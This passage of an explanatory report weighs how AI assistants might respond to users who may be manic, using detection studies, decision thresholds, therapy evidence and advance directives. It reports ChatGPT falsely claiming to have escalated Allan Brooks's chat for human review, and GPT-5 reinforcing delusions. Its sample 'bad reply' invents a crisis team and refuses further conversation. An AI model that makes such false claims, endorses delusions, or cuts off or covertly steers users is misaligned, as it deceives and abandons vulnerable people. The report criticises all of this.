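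The types of error are more informative than the totals. The clinicians' most common answer was wrong in 17 cases where a symptom was absent, and in 14 of these it was "present". GPT-5.1 was wrong in 37 such cases, but it answered "present" in only 9 and "not assessable" in the rest. It chose "not assessable" especially often for signs that have to be seen, such as restlessness (63 percent). This suggests that a model need not be quick to report symptoms that are absent. But the researchers had told it to rely strictly on the text and had offered "not assessable" as an answer, whereas an assistant in a chat has to write some reply when a user says "keep going".

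The study is limited evidence about the manic user because trained psychiatrists conducted the interviews. The transcripts therefore contained answers to the questions needed for a diagnosis, which a week of conversation about physics probably wouldn't contain. All three patients were also ill, so the study can't show how often GPT-5.1 would see mania in someone who was healthy, excited and short of sleep.

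*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how well models judge capacity. The researchers gave three models written summaries of 234 real cases from Turkish courts. A board of three specialists had already recommended whether each person needed a guardian, a more limited measure or neither. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the board in 86.3 percent of cases. After correcting for chance agreement, the three models scored between 0.60 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement.

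The models did much worse with people who were partly able to manage their own affairs. Accuracy was only about 30 percent for the category of people who ask for a guardian because of old age, disability or serious illness. The models usually recommended the stricter form of guardianship for people with a mental disorder instead. Aydogan and colleagues see this as a serious failure, since it takes away the most autonomy from people who still have a good deal of it. Missing information partly explains the errors, because the summaries left out whether the person had asked for a guardian, which the law requires for this category. Still, the manic user, who may be able to decide about tonight but not about their savings, is also a borderline case.

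The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common illness is in the group. When a model recommended the stricter guardianship, the board agreed 92 to 95 percent of the time, but the board had recommended it for 66 percent of the people in the study. The best figures for any of the models were catching 94 percent of the people who were ill and clearing 90 percent of those who weren't. If a model did that well with a million ChatGPT users, 700 of them ill, it would make 658 correct flags and 99,930 false alarms. Fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be right. This calculation is only illustrative, because the task is different, but it shows why good accuracy in a clinic doesn't carry over to a chatbot.

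The Turkish cases were also easier in one respect, because specialists had already examined each person and the summaries included their findings. In the paper's sample summary, the psychiatrist found "impaired insight and judgment", which an assistant would have to discover for itself. Nearly half of the people had dementia, and only about 1 percent had bipolar disorder.

A model's expressions of doubt, such as "I may be wrong about this", are not much help in deciding when to trust it. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 35 doctors and psychologists on fictional cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions. The models scored much higher than the humans on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, but their scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. In both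 groups, ratings of how well a person functioned were not significantly related to decisions about whether that person needed constant support. These were not judgements about insight, but the results are a reason for caution there too.

There is also no perfect standard for scoring the models. Pairs of clinicians in the study by Lenz and colleagues gave the same answer for only about 65 percent of symptoms. In OpenAI's tests, experts agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. With this much disagreement, it would be very hard to show that a detector clears 99.9 percent of healthy users rather than 99 percent. That difference determines whether most of its alarms are very unreliable or only doubtful.

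### Errors that fall on particular groups

An overall error rate can hide much higher rates for some users. Aydogan and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between men and women or between people over and under 65, but their sample was too small to rule out modest differences. They reported no comparison by ethnicity, religion or first language, which seem more likely to affect how a model interprets someone's writing. At the Maudsley, human assessors found incapacity more often in some ethnic groups, and researchers could only partly explain why. Models that learn from human judgements might show the same pattern.

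Suppose, for illustration, that members of a religious minority make up 2 percent of users, and that a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. The overall false alarm rate would rise only from 1 percent to 1.08 percent, which a developer could easily overlook. But a healthy member of the minority would be five times as likely as other healthy users to have an assistant treat their beliefs as a symptom.

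## Which response fits which degree of doubt?

An assistant will rarely know whether the person writing "keep going" is ill, but it still has to reply. Some replies do a healthy person so little harm that a slight suspicion of illness justifies them, while others require near certainty. A short calculation gives rough thresholds.

### A threshold for acting

Let *p* be the chance that the user lacks insight. Let *B* be the benefit of a response if they do, and *C* its cost if they don't, both compared with simply continuing. On average, the response gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worth making when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranged, this becomes:

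*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose asking "How do you feel after so little sleep?" helps the manic user 20 times as much as it harms the tired researcher. With *B* = 20 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 1/21, so the question is justified once *p* is above 4.8 percent. If ending the chat would help one user as much as it would hurt the other, *B* equals *C*, and ending it is justified only if *p* is above 50 percent. Doctors reason the same way when they decide whether to start treatment before they are certain of the diagnosis.

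Nobody has measured *B* or *C* for any of these responses. The values below are invented, and one unit is the annoyance of one needless question.

| Response | *B* | *C* | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point out a real error in the theory | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Ask how the user feels, and keep working | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Suggest sleep again after "don't", and keep working | 15 | 3 | 16.7% |
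| Stop adding to the theory because the user may be ill, but keep talking | 30 | 15 | 33.3% |
| Change the subject | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| End the chat | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Alert a relative without permission | 30 | 90 | 75% |

The two users have written almost the same thing, so *p* starts out the same for both. In the earlier group of 1,000 short sleepers who write "keep going", 100 are manic. Asking all of them how they feel brings 2,000 units of benefit (100 × 20) and 900 units of harm (900 × 1). Ending all their chats brings the same benefit but 18,000 units of harm. At 10 percent, then, the assistant should ask both users how they feel, but it shouldn't bring up sleep again as advice. A flag from the less accurate detector described earlier, which is right 5.9 percent of the time, would barely justify asking. A flag that is right 38.7 percent of the time would also justify holding back from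 the theory.

The question is more useful than its own *B* suggests, because the answer changes *p*. Suppose 60 of the 100 manic users reply that they no longer need sleep, and so do 18 of the 900 healthy ones. Of the 78 people who give this answer, 77 percent are manic. Of the other 922, only 40 are manic, or 4.3 percent, which is too low to justify asking again. The assistant now has good reason to treat the two groups differently, although it has still missed those 40 manic users.

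At 77 percent, every response in the table has passed its threshold, including alerting a relative. This means each is better than carrying on as before, but some are better than others. The average gain is 19.6 units for holding back from the theory while still talking, 10.8 for ending the chat and 2.3 for alerting a relative. With these values, ending the chat is never the best choice, however sure the assistant is, because holding back from the theory helps the manic user more and harms the researcher less. Comparing the responses with each other also means the assistant should wait longer before holding back, which is better than continuing once *p* reaches 33 percent but better than asking a question only once *p* reaches 58 percent.

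### What the rule leaves out

The thresholds are only as accurate as the guesses behind them. If the question helps the manic user by 5 units instead of 20, its threshold rises from 4.8 to 16.7 percent. For ending the chat, *B* could even be negative, since a deluded person might see a sudden ending as proof of a plot. In that case, no value of *p* would justify ending the chat.

The rule also treats each reply as if it were the only one. A first question about sleep may do the researcher almost no harm, but a third in one night is insulting, and a manic user who has brushed off two is less likely to think about the next. If the third question would do 5 units of harm to a healthy user and only 5 units of good to a manic one, it requires the same 50 percent probability of mania as ending the chat. Healthy people whom the assistant keeps misjudging might be harmed this way every week.

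A user who feels managed by the assistant may later stop mentioning how they sleep, or move to a chatbot that asks no questions. *C* should include this loss of trust, but an assistant can't observe it within one conversation.

The rule's most serious omission is rights. It adds up good and harm, so a large enough *B* can justify almost anything. If someone put the benefit of alerting a relative at 10,000 units, the threshold would fall to 0.9 percent, and more than 99 in every 100 alerts could concern people who were well. The sliding scale has a similar weakness, because a person's own decision counts for less as the stakes rise. A better approach is to let people's rights determine which responses are allowed, and to use the rule only to choose among those. Secretly writing dull answers would then be ruled out, whatever the benefit.

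### Declining to endorse and declining to talk

An assistant can say that a proof fails at its second step without judging anyone's state of mind, so the first row of the table has a cost of zero and a threshold of zero. When the assistant can't check a claim, it can say that nothing yet shows the claim to be true, again without concluding that the user lacks insight or capacity.

An assistant might decline to write the next page because of a problem in the work or because of concern about the user. If the page would build on a false step, that is reason enough to decline, and the assistant should say so to either user. If the step is sound and the assistant holds back because of the short nights, it is acting on a judgement about the person, and the 33 percent threshold applies. It would be dishonest for the assistant to blame the step in that case.

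The assistant needs far stronger grounds to refuse to talk at all. The user has asked for the conversation, so the assistant would have to conclude that they can't make this decision, which is harder to show than a lack of insight. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that the manic user doesn't know they are ill, and that half of the people in that state can still decide how to spend an evening. The chance that this user can't decide is then only 40 percent, below the threshold for ending the chat. The assistant would also need reason to think that any further conversation, even about the user's day, would do harm, and that silence would do less. It will hardly ever have such a reason in a chat about a physics theory.

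### Listen, empathize, agree, partner

Clinicians have long had to talk to people who reject both the diagnosis and the help, and much of their technique lies between going along with a patient and overruling them. Xavier Amador, who introduced the SUMD scale of insight, developed one such method with the psychiatrist Aaron Beck after making mistakes with his own brother, who has schizophrenia. Amador (2026), in *When Patients Don't Know They Are Ill*, describes its four parts, which give it the name LEAP:

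- **Listen.** Repeat back what the person has said, without judging it, and ask whether you understood. The aim is to learn their goals and feelings.
- **Empathize.** Respond to the feeling that the belief produces. Someone who thinks the CIA is after them is frightened, and anyone would be.
- **Agree.** Look for common ground, which may be a problem such as insomnia or loneliness and needn't be an illness. Write it down together.
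- **Partner.** Offer help with what you have both agreed on.

A clinician using LEAP asks permission before giving an opinion and may ask to delay giving it. If the patient insists on hearing it, the clinician apologizes, admits that the opinion could be wrong and suggests that they agree to disagree. In the Psychwire interview *How to help someone come to terms with their illness*, Amador explains that the method aims to change what people do, not to make them accept that they are ill. It might succeed, for example, with a patient who takes the medicine but still insists they don't need it.

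Common ground with the manic user is easy to find. They want the theory to be right, don't want to announce it with a mistake in it, and might agree that a list of unproved steps would be useful. The assistant can discuss all of this without using the word "manic". The list also makes it easier for the user to stop for the night, because they won't lose anything.

Some of the method suits an assistant badly. The Henry Amador Center on Anosognosia's *LEAP (Listen - Empathize - Agree - Partner)*, a handout of tips and scripts, advises people not to correct or contradict, and to postpone opinions that might hurt. A patient's brother can put off saying whether he believes in the CIA plot, but an assistant that has praised a theory for five days has already given an opinion, and the longer it delays, the longer that praise goes uncorrected. The user may also be asking for a straight answer, as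 Allan Brooks did more than 50 times. Saying "I could be wrong" is fair when nobody can rule out the surveillance a user fears, but it would be misleading about a plain error in algebra. Amador also tells clinicians to link a patient's goals to the symptoms they are targeting without discussing the link openly. An assistant that did this would be steering the user towards a hidden aim.

Amador says clinicians' fears that empathy reinforces delusions are unfounded. He may be right about skilled clinicians, but models often mix empathy with endorsement. The human raters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* noted that GPT-5 in ChatGPT once redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence, apparently by borrowing the user's vocabulary. When they used the same model outside the app, it consistently challenged false claims but often began with a short remark that seemed to validate them.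 Aquilina and colleagues call the clinical ideal "non-collusive empathy", which means accepting the distress without endorsing the delusion, much as OpenAI's rule requires.

The Center describes LEAP as "evidence-based", but its handout cites no trial, and Amador cites none in the 2026 interview. The case for the method there is based on clinical experience and the reasonable point that people don't accept help from someone who has just insulted them.

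### Examining a belief together

Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis has far more trial evidence. The therapist treats the delusion as one explanation among several, without endorsing or attacking it. Therapist and patient discuss how the belief began, what supports it, what else might explain the same facts, and how they could test it. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, describes psychological treatment in general as a balance of support and "gentle confrontation". A therapist might ask the manic user which experiment would disprove the theory and then help them plan it.

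Cognitive behavioural therapy has modest effects. *Cognitive behavioural therapy for the treatment of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Berendsen, Berendse and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 meta-analyses of randomized trials. Across 27 trials, the effect on delusions at the end of treatment was 0.36 standard deviations (likely range 0.22 to 0.51), so the average treated patient did better than about 64 percent of the comparison group. At later follow-ups, the evidence became weak or the effects were no longer significant.

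Other versions of the therapy haven't clearly done better. Metacognitive training teaches people to notice habits of thought such as jumping to conclusions. *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, a 2025 review, found effects on delusions of 0.38 to 0.64 in three meta-analyses and no significant effect in two others. It graded all the evidence as weak. Shorter treatments are closer to what could happen in a chat. *Brief psychological interventions for schizophrenia* (2025) reports small to medium effects on delusions, but from only five studies.

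Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, tested a therapy that leaves the belief alone and works on feelings, sleep and self-esteem. They randomly assigned 94 patients to 25 sessions over six months or to a waiting list. The effect on delusions was 0.45 in favour of the therapy, but the uncertainty ranged from −0.36 to 1.26, so it could easily have been due to chance. Sleep did improve, by 0.49. So it may be possible to help someone sleep without first changing what they believe, which is roughly what Amador recommends. But only two of the 94 patients had delusions of grandeur, and people who feel persecuted usually want relief, unlike the manic user.

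Teaching people about their illness seems to do little to improve their insight. *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 21 treatment studies in which education about the illness had no significant effect on insight and cognitive therapy had a small effect. An assistant shouldn't expect the manic user to recognize themselves in a paragraph on the symptoms of mania.

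All or most of these patients had a schizophrenia-type disorder, and they had agreed to see a therapist. The results give little reason to hope that one good reply will end a delusion, but they suggest that examining a belief calmly is at least as useful as avoiding it.

### Trials of chatbots that question beliefs

Chatbots can change firmly held false beliefs in people who aren't ill. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 2,193 American adults in two experiments to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, a conversation with GPT-5.2 about the evidence lowered the average rating by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a conversation about an unrelated topic. The difference is 0.88 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of cognitive therapy on delusions, although the two measures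 aren't directly comparable. About 23 percent of those who initially leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it.

The first experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did halving the length of its replies. When the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or arguments, the drop shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a whole conversation. An assistant therefore does better to say briefly and specifically what is wrong than to hide its disagreement or soften it into general warmth.

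We don't know how much of this would carry over to the manic user. Costello and colleagues studied conspiracy theories, which many people share, and measured belief straight after the conversation. A delusion by definition resists the kind of evidence that worked here. When they pooled this experiment with two earlier ones, the effect was larger in people who trusted AI more, which is mildly encouraging because the manic user trusts the assistant a great deal.

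Tone may still affect whether people listen. In *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) had 389 Chinese adults imagine an everyday setback, such as a failed presentation, and a gloomy thought about it. Each person then read one of four replies that the researchers had drafted with an AI model and edited.

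| Style of reply | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | How pushy or preachy it felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 0.29 | 3.00 |
| Empathy only | 0.58 | 2.67 |
| Questions about the evidence only | 0.77 | 3.41 |
| Empathy, then questions | 1.00 | 2.84 |

Empathy followed by questions lowered belief most and provoked less resistance than questions alone. But most participants were students under 26 imagining someone else's bad day. People are also usually glad to stop believing they are incompetent, while giving up the belief that one has changed physics is a loss.

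Neither experiment involved patients with psychosis or mania. *Efficacy of a 6-month supported online programme (Feeling Safer)* (2025) describes a larger, planned trial of online help for 484 patients with lasting persecutory delusions. Therapists, graduate psychologists or peer workers will support them through the programme, which is not an open-ended chatbot.

### Peer workers' objection to clinical language

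Peer workers have been through mental illness or addiction themselves and now support others. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe workshops with 16 peer workers and 10 people who use their services at an organization in New Jersey. They discussed an AI tool that would suggest resources during support sessions. Participants objected that models default to words like "patient", "compliance" and "treatment" instead of the participants' own terms, "service user", "choice" and "recovery journey".

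They objected that clinical words present the speaker as the expert and turn a conversation between equals into a hierarchy. They also worried that a model would treat a way of surviving hardship as a symptom. One peer worker pointed out that advice to get eight hours of sleep is useless to someone who doesn't know where they will sleep that night. Another warned that a system that automatically calls the police to protect its owner from liability can endanger the person it is meant to help, and said that the first thing to ask is "are you safe".

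Twenty-six people from one organization can't represent everyone who has been manic, and some people find a diagnosis a relief. But their criticism applies even to LEAP, since the Center's handout calls people who refuse help "non-compliant" and "treatment resistant". Peer language also has limits in a chat with strangers, because the tired researcher isn't on a recovery journey and would be baffled to hear about one. Ordinary words about hours, feelings and plans work for both users.

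### A good reply and a bad one

Suppose that the theory has a gap in its second step and that the assistant called it a breakthrough on Monday. The user writes, "Don't tell me to rest, keep going." A good reply might be:

> I can keep working on this with you. I'd start with step two, because it assumes energy is conserved in your new variable and nothing before it shows that. The rest depends on that step, so I won't write the next part as if it were proven. I was wrong to call this a breakthrough on Monday, because the gap was already there. We can go through step two now, and I'll list what's still open so you can pick it up whenever you like. You've mentioned sleeping three hours a night this week. How do you feel when you wake up?

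A bad reply might be:

> It makes sense that you can't switch off when you're carrying a discovery this big. But your reduced sleep and grandiosity are symptoms of a manic episode, and you may lack insight into your condition. I've alerted a crisis team, who will review this conversation. For your safety, I can't talk to you again until you comply with treatment.

The bad reply endorses the user's theory while rejecting the user. Its opening sentence confirms that the discovery is real, which is probably the part the manic user will remember. It then gives a diagnosis that the assistant can't make, in language the peer workers would recognize. The crisis team it mentions doesn't exist. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports a similar false promise in Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had escalated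 the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it couldn't do. The reply's last sentence ends the chat based only on one message and a week of short nights. The reply never mentions the gap in step two, the one thing the assistant actually knows.

The good reply is still an override, because the assistant doesn't write the page the user asked for. But it withholds the page because of the gap in step two, not the user's short nights. If step two were sound, the assistant could write the next part and keep only the last two sentences of this reply. The assistant also respects "don't tell me to rest", since it asks about waking up only once and a question isn't advice.

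The good reply would lose marks under the criteria in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* because it doesn't suggest professional help. That criterion makes sense for a test in which every user is psychotic, but when perhaps one user in ten is ill, it is better to wait for the user's answer before suggesting help.

If the answer is "Awful, but it's due at noon," the assistant should drop the subject and continue with step two. If it is "I don't need sleep any more," *p* has risen sharply. The assistant could ask permission to raise the subject, as Amador does: "Can I tell you what worries me about that?" If the user agrees, it can explain that suddenly needing much less sleep is sometimes the start of an illness that feels wonderful at first, and ask who knows them well enough to say whether they seem different this week. It can suggest a doctor in the same message and keep checking step two whatever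 they decide.

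## Can a user decide in advance?

People who have been manic before often know how their episodes begin and what has helped. If they tell an assistant this while they are well and say how it should respond, it can follow their decision instead of guessing. Psychiatrists and lawyers have debated such instructions since the 1970s, though nearly all the evidence comes from psychiatric care.

### Asking others to overrule you

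A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which a person says, while well, what care they want if they become too ill to decide. It might list preferred medicines, early signs of relapse and whom to call.

In a self-binding directive, the person also asks others to overrule them during a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) describes this as consenting in advance to involuntary admission and treatment. Such a directive is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be untied.

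### What people with bipolar disorder think

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for someone to state that others should respect their care plan even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. Seventy-seven percent said yes, 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent said no.

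Of the 932, 565 also gave reasons that were clear enough to analyse. Many gave more than one.

| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Unsure (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My thinking is distorted when I'm unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking can still be valid when I'm unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| The plan would be hard to write or apply | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| It would take away rights or respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

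One supporter had already given mental health staff permission to detain them, and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." An opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another opponent enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state, and expected a psychiatrist to press them to accept treatment for it. Most practical worries were that a plan might be out of date or not fit the situation, and one person feared what their controlling family might do with it.

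Support among all people with bipolar disorder probably differs from 77 percent. Only about 6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed this survey or a parallel one for carers, and those who gave reasons were mostly white British women. The question also began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. But many respondents knew what they were endorsing, since a third of those who gave reasons had been detained in hospital. Detention was more common among supporters (36 percent) than opponents (25 percent).

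### Do directives reduce compulsory admission?

The best recent evidence is a French trial by Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*. They randomly assigned 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or schizoaffective disorder, who had all been hospitalised involuntarily within the past year, to one of two groups. One group could write a directive with a peer worker's help, while the other received usual care and information about directives.

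Over the next 12 months, hospitals admitted 27.0 percent of the first group against their will, compared with 39.9 percent of the second. The shares with any admission, voluntary or not, were 35.7 and 39.9 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the directives may have helped people go into hospital willingly more than they kept people out.

It isn't clear that the directives themselves made the difference. About 25 fewer people in the first group were admitted involuntarily than would have been at the second group's rate. But only 29 people in the first group used their directive in a crisis, and others complied with it in 22 of those cases. Talking to a peer worker, or thinking through the early signs of relapse, may have helped more than the finished directive.

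Tinland and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of five earlier trials in which advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25 percent. But *Advance decision-making in mental health*, a paper on legal reform in England and Wales, notes that reviews of the trials disagree and that two larger studies found no overall reduction in compulsory treatment. Most of these trials tested plans that patients and their clinicians had agreed on, so they don't show whether it helps to overrule people who asked for this in advance.

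### Which self has authority?

The best-known philosophical dispute about advance directives concerns dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed painting, though she painted much the same picture every day. Dworkin asked what we should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia.

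Dworkin thought we should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life as a whole goes well by their own standards. Margo still had experiential interests but could no longer form views about her critical ones. In his view, autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their own character, so her earlier decision keeps its authority unless she changes her mind while competent.

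The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people have no overall plan for their lives that a directive could protect. People also sign directives without knowing what dementia would be like for them, and once they find out, they can no longer revise them. She thought it wrong to let a contented woman die for the sake of values that no longer meant anything to her.

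Dresser's objections are weaker for mania because it passes. The person who wrote the directive recovers, lives with the results and can say whether it was a good idea. Someone who has had three episodes also knows much more about the next one than Margo could have known about dementia. Dresser's approach could also favour stopping a manic user, because it protects present interests, which can differ from present wishes, and the user has an interest in still having a job and savings next month.

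Dworkin's argument also has limits here, because he would let a competent change of mind cancel an earlier decision, and a manic user may still be competent to decide how to spend an evening. Most of the respondents who gave Gergel and colleagues their reasons also seemed to assume that others would act on a directive only after the person had lost capacity. A useful early warning has to come before then, so an assistant's authority to give one must come from the user having specifically agreed to be warned while they still have capacity.

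The respondent who likes being manic differs because they also hold this view while well. They disagree with the psychiatrist whether they are well or manic, so they wouldn't write an advance directive that others could use to override their wishes during an episode.

### Advance choices in England and Wales

The *Mental Health Act 2025* introduces "advance choice documents", in which a person who has capacity records their decisions, wishes or feelings about being admitted, detained or treated in hospital, in case they later lack capacity. Health bodies must arrange for people to get information and suitable help with writing one, including a conversation with someone qualified. They must also consider the particular benefits of doing this within 12 months of leaving hospital. The section on these documents had not come into force by May 2026.

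Under other sections of the Act, clinicians must consider a patient's relevant written statements when they decide on treatment. If the patient has validly refused a medicine in advance, clinicians need a compelling reason and a second doctor's certificate to give it, except in some urgent cases. A compelling reason is that no suitable alternative exists, or that the patient has ruled out the alternatives too.

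The Act therefore gives more force to "don't give me this drug" than to "admit me early, whatever I say". Doctors have to consider the second request, but it doesn't bind them or the patient. These rules don't apply to chatbots, so whether a user can arrange in advance for an assistant to overrule them depends on what the company allows.

### A rule for an assistant

*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) proposes digital advance statements that build a person's relapse plan into how an AI behaves. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes an earlier version of the proposal. The user, ideally with a clinician, lists the themes of past delusions and the early warning signs, and gives the AI permission to "gently intervene" if they return. The user can also write a message for the AI to show them later. The proposal hasn't been tested in a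 trial.

Suppose that the manic user had an earlier episode, recovered, and told the assistant in March, "If I write all night about a discovery, stop and suggest I call my sister." This leaves a lot open. "All night" could mean until two or until dawn, and "stop" could mean ending the chat. A more precise version might be:

> If I write to you after 2 a.m. two nights running about a discovery of mine, don't add to it until the next afternoon. Show me my note from March and suggest I call my sister. You can still talk to me about anything else.

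Following this rule still overrides the user, who is now asking for the next page, but it is much easier to defend than a decision the assistant makes by itself. OpenAI's 2026 rules forbid treating a guess about the user's wishes as a decision, but here the user did decide. The assistant can also explain itself honestly without a diagnosis by saying, "You asked me in March to do this." *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) cites interviews with people who felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot's safety limits cut them off, especially when they couldn't see why. A user who wrote the limit would at least know the reason.

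A smaller share of such a rule's alarms would also be false, because the people who set it are more likely to become manic and know their own warning signs. Suppose 1,000 people with past episodes use it for a year, and 200 become manic again. If the rule stops 150 of those 200, along with 100 people who are merely busy, then 60 percent of the people it stops are manic, compared with 5.9 percent of those flagged by the detector in the earlier example. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how much a user's knowledge of their own illness could add.

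### Who decides that the condition is met?

The model can tell whether it is after 2 a.m. if the app gives it the time of each message, but it has to judge whether the user is writing about "a discovery of mine". It could get this wrong if the user is editing a novel about a physicist, or has learned to call the discovery "the project". A rule that relies more on times and counts leaves less for the model to interpret, but will more often stop a tired researcher who set the rule last year and now has a deadline.

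The user could let their sister decide instead. She knows them and can hear how fast they are talking, but she may be asleep, and not everyone has a relative they would trust with this. As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could apply a mild rule itself and leave anything more drastic to a person the user has chosen.

Some of the survey's respondents worried that others might act on a directive while the person could still decide for themselves. That risk is serious when the result is hospitalization, but a mistake does much less harm when it only delays a page of theory until the next afternoon.

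### Can the user cancel the rule mid-episode?

A rule that the user can cancel at any moment will probably fail when they need it. Under OpenAI's rules, saying "forget what I said in March" would be enough to cancel it. But if the user can never cancel the rule, the company is holding a competent adult to an old decision that they may have good reason to change.

A middle course is to let the user cancel at any time, but have the change take effect only after a waiting period they chose while well. One night would be enough for the researcher, who could cancel on Wednesday to work late on Thursday. It wouldn't be enough for mania, which can last for weeks, so someone with long episodes might choose a week, or ask that their sister confirm the change. The person who feared a controlling family would be wise not to require a relative's confirmation.

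The length of the delay should also depend on what the rule does. A rule that only shows the user their own note needs no delay, because they can read it and carry on. A delay makes more sense for a rule that pauses discussion of the theory. The user can get around either rule by opening another chatbot, which makes the rule less effective but also less dangerous if they wrote it badly.

### Privacy

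To follow the rule, the company has to store it, check when the user writes and what about, and perhaps keep the sister's phone number. The rule may reveal a psychiatric history. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024) suggests a directive that also covers data. An app would ask for the directive before use, collect only what the person had agreed to, and collect nothing if there was no directive.

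The user can also reveal less by describing the behaviour and leaving out the diagnosis, as the rule above does. The assistant then won't see "bipolar disorder" at the start of every chat and discount what the user says about ordinary matters.

### What products offer in 2026

The closest existing feature is ChatGPT's Trusted Contact. In February, OpenAI said it would notify someone when a user "may need additional support", which could have included mania. The version OpenAI launched in May covers only self-harm, and in August the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* described the trigger as talk of suicide.

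The contact has to accept an invitation within a week. If the system later flags a chat, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and staff try to review the case within an hour. The user can remove the contact at any time, so even if the feature covered mania, someone could switch it off during an episode.

The feature also helps only people who have found it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter asked several users, and none had received an alert about it. A colleague opened a new account and asked the voice version about the feature, which at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no figures.

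Meta alerts parents when a teenager's chats with its AI suggest a risk of suicide, ABC News reported in *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). An adult who wants to plan for mania can type a rule into the custom instructions that ChatGPT and some other assistants offer. The model will usually receive the rule in new chats, but the user can delete it as easily as they wrote it.

### People in a first episode

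Someone who has never been manic has no reason to set a rule for it in advance. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis. Within eight weeks he was severely manic and believed he could protect Europe from American tariffs with a method he had found for predicting the stock market. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen with chatbot use were also in a first episode.

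*The Agony of Opacity* therefore suggests inviting all users to describe their own signs of crisis and the help they would want. This could also make the subject less embarrassing. But probably few people would accept. In the French trial, only 7 percent of the group that received information without a peer worker wrote a directive, though everyone in that group had recently been hospitalized against their will. People who have never been ill have even less reason to write one.

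Inviting a user to decide in advance is more likely to work after a first episode. Seven months after leaving hospital, the man in Østergaard's report had no symptoms, was working full-time, and knew his warning signs.

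## How could these judgments be audited?

If an assistant decides whether users may be manic, someone should check how often it is right. Doctors can check a quick infection test against a slower, more reliable one, but no scan or blood test can show whether a manic user knew at the time that they were ill. An auditor can only compare the assistant's judgement with other judgements, such as those of clinicians, other models, or the user once the episode is over.

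### How far clinicians agree

Clinicians are the obvious choice to audit these judgments, but they often disagree. In the OpenAI tests mentioned earlier, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model replies and agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two people marking replies at random would match quite often.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If *a* is the share of replies on which two raters agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

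kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Agreement of 74 percent, the middle of OpenAI's range, can be moderate or hardly any beyond chance, depending on how often the clinicians mark replies as bad. If each clinician marks half the replies as bad, they will both say "bad" by chance 25 percent of the time and both say "good" another 25 percent. That makes *e* 50 percent and kappa 0.24/0.50, or 0.48. If each marks only a fifth as bad, they will both say "bad" by chance 4 percent of the time and both say "good" 64 percent. That makes *e* 68 percent and kappa 0.06/0.32, or 0.19.

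OpenAI's announcement gives neither a kappa nor the share of replies that clinicians marked as bad. It calls the reliability "fair", which on one common scale means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, though the company may have used the word loosely.

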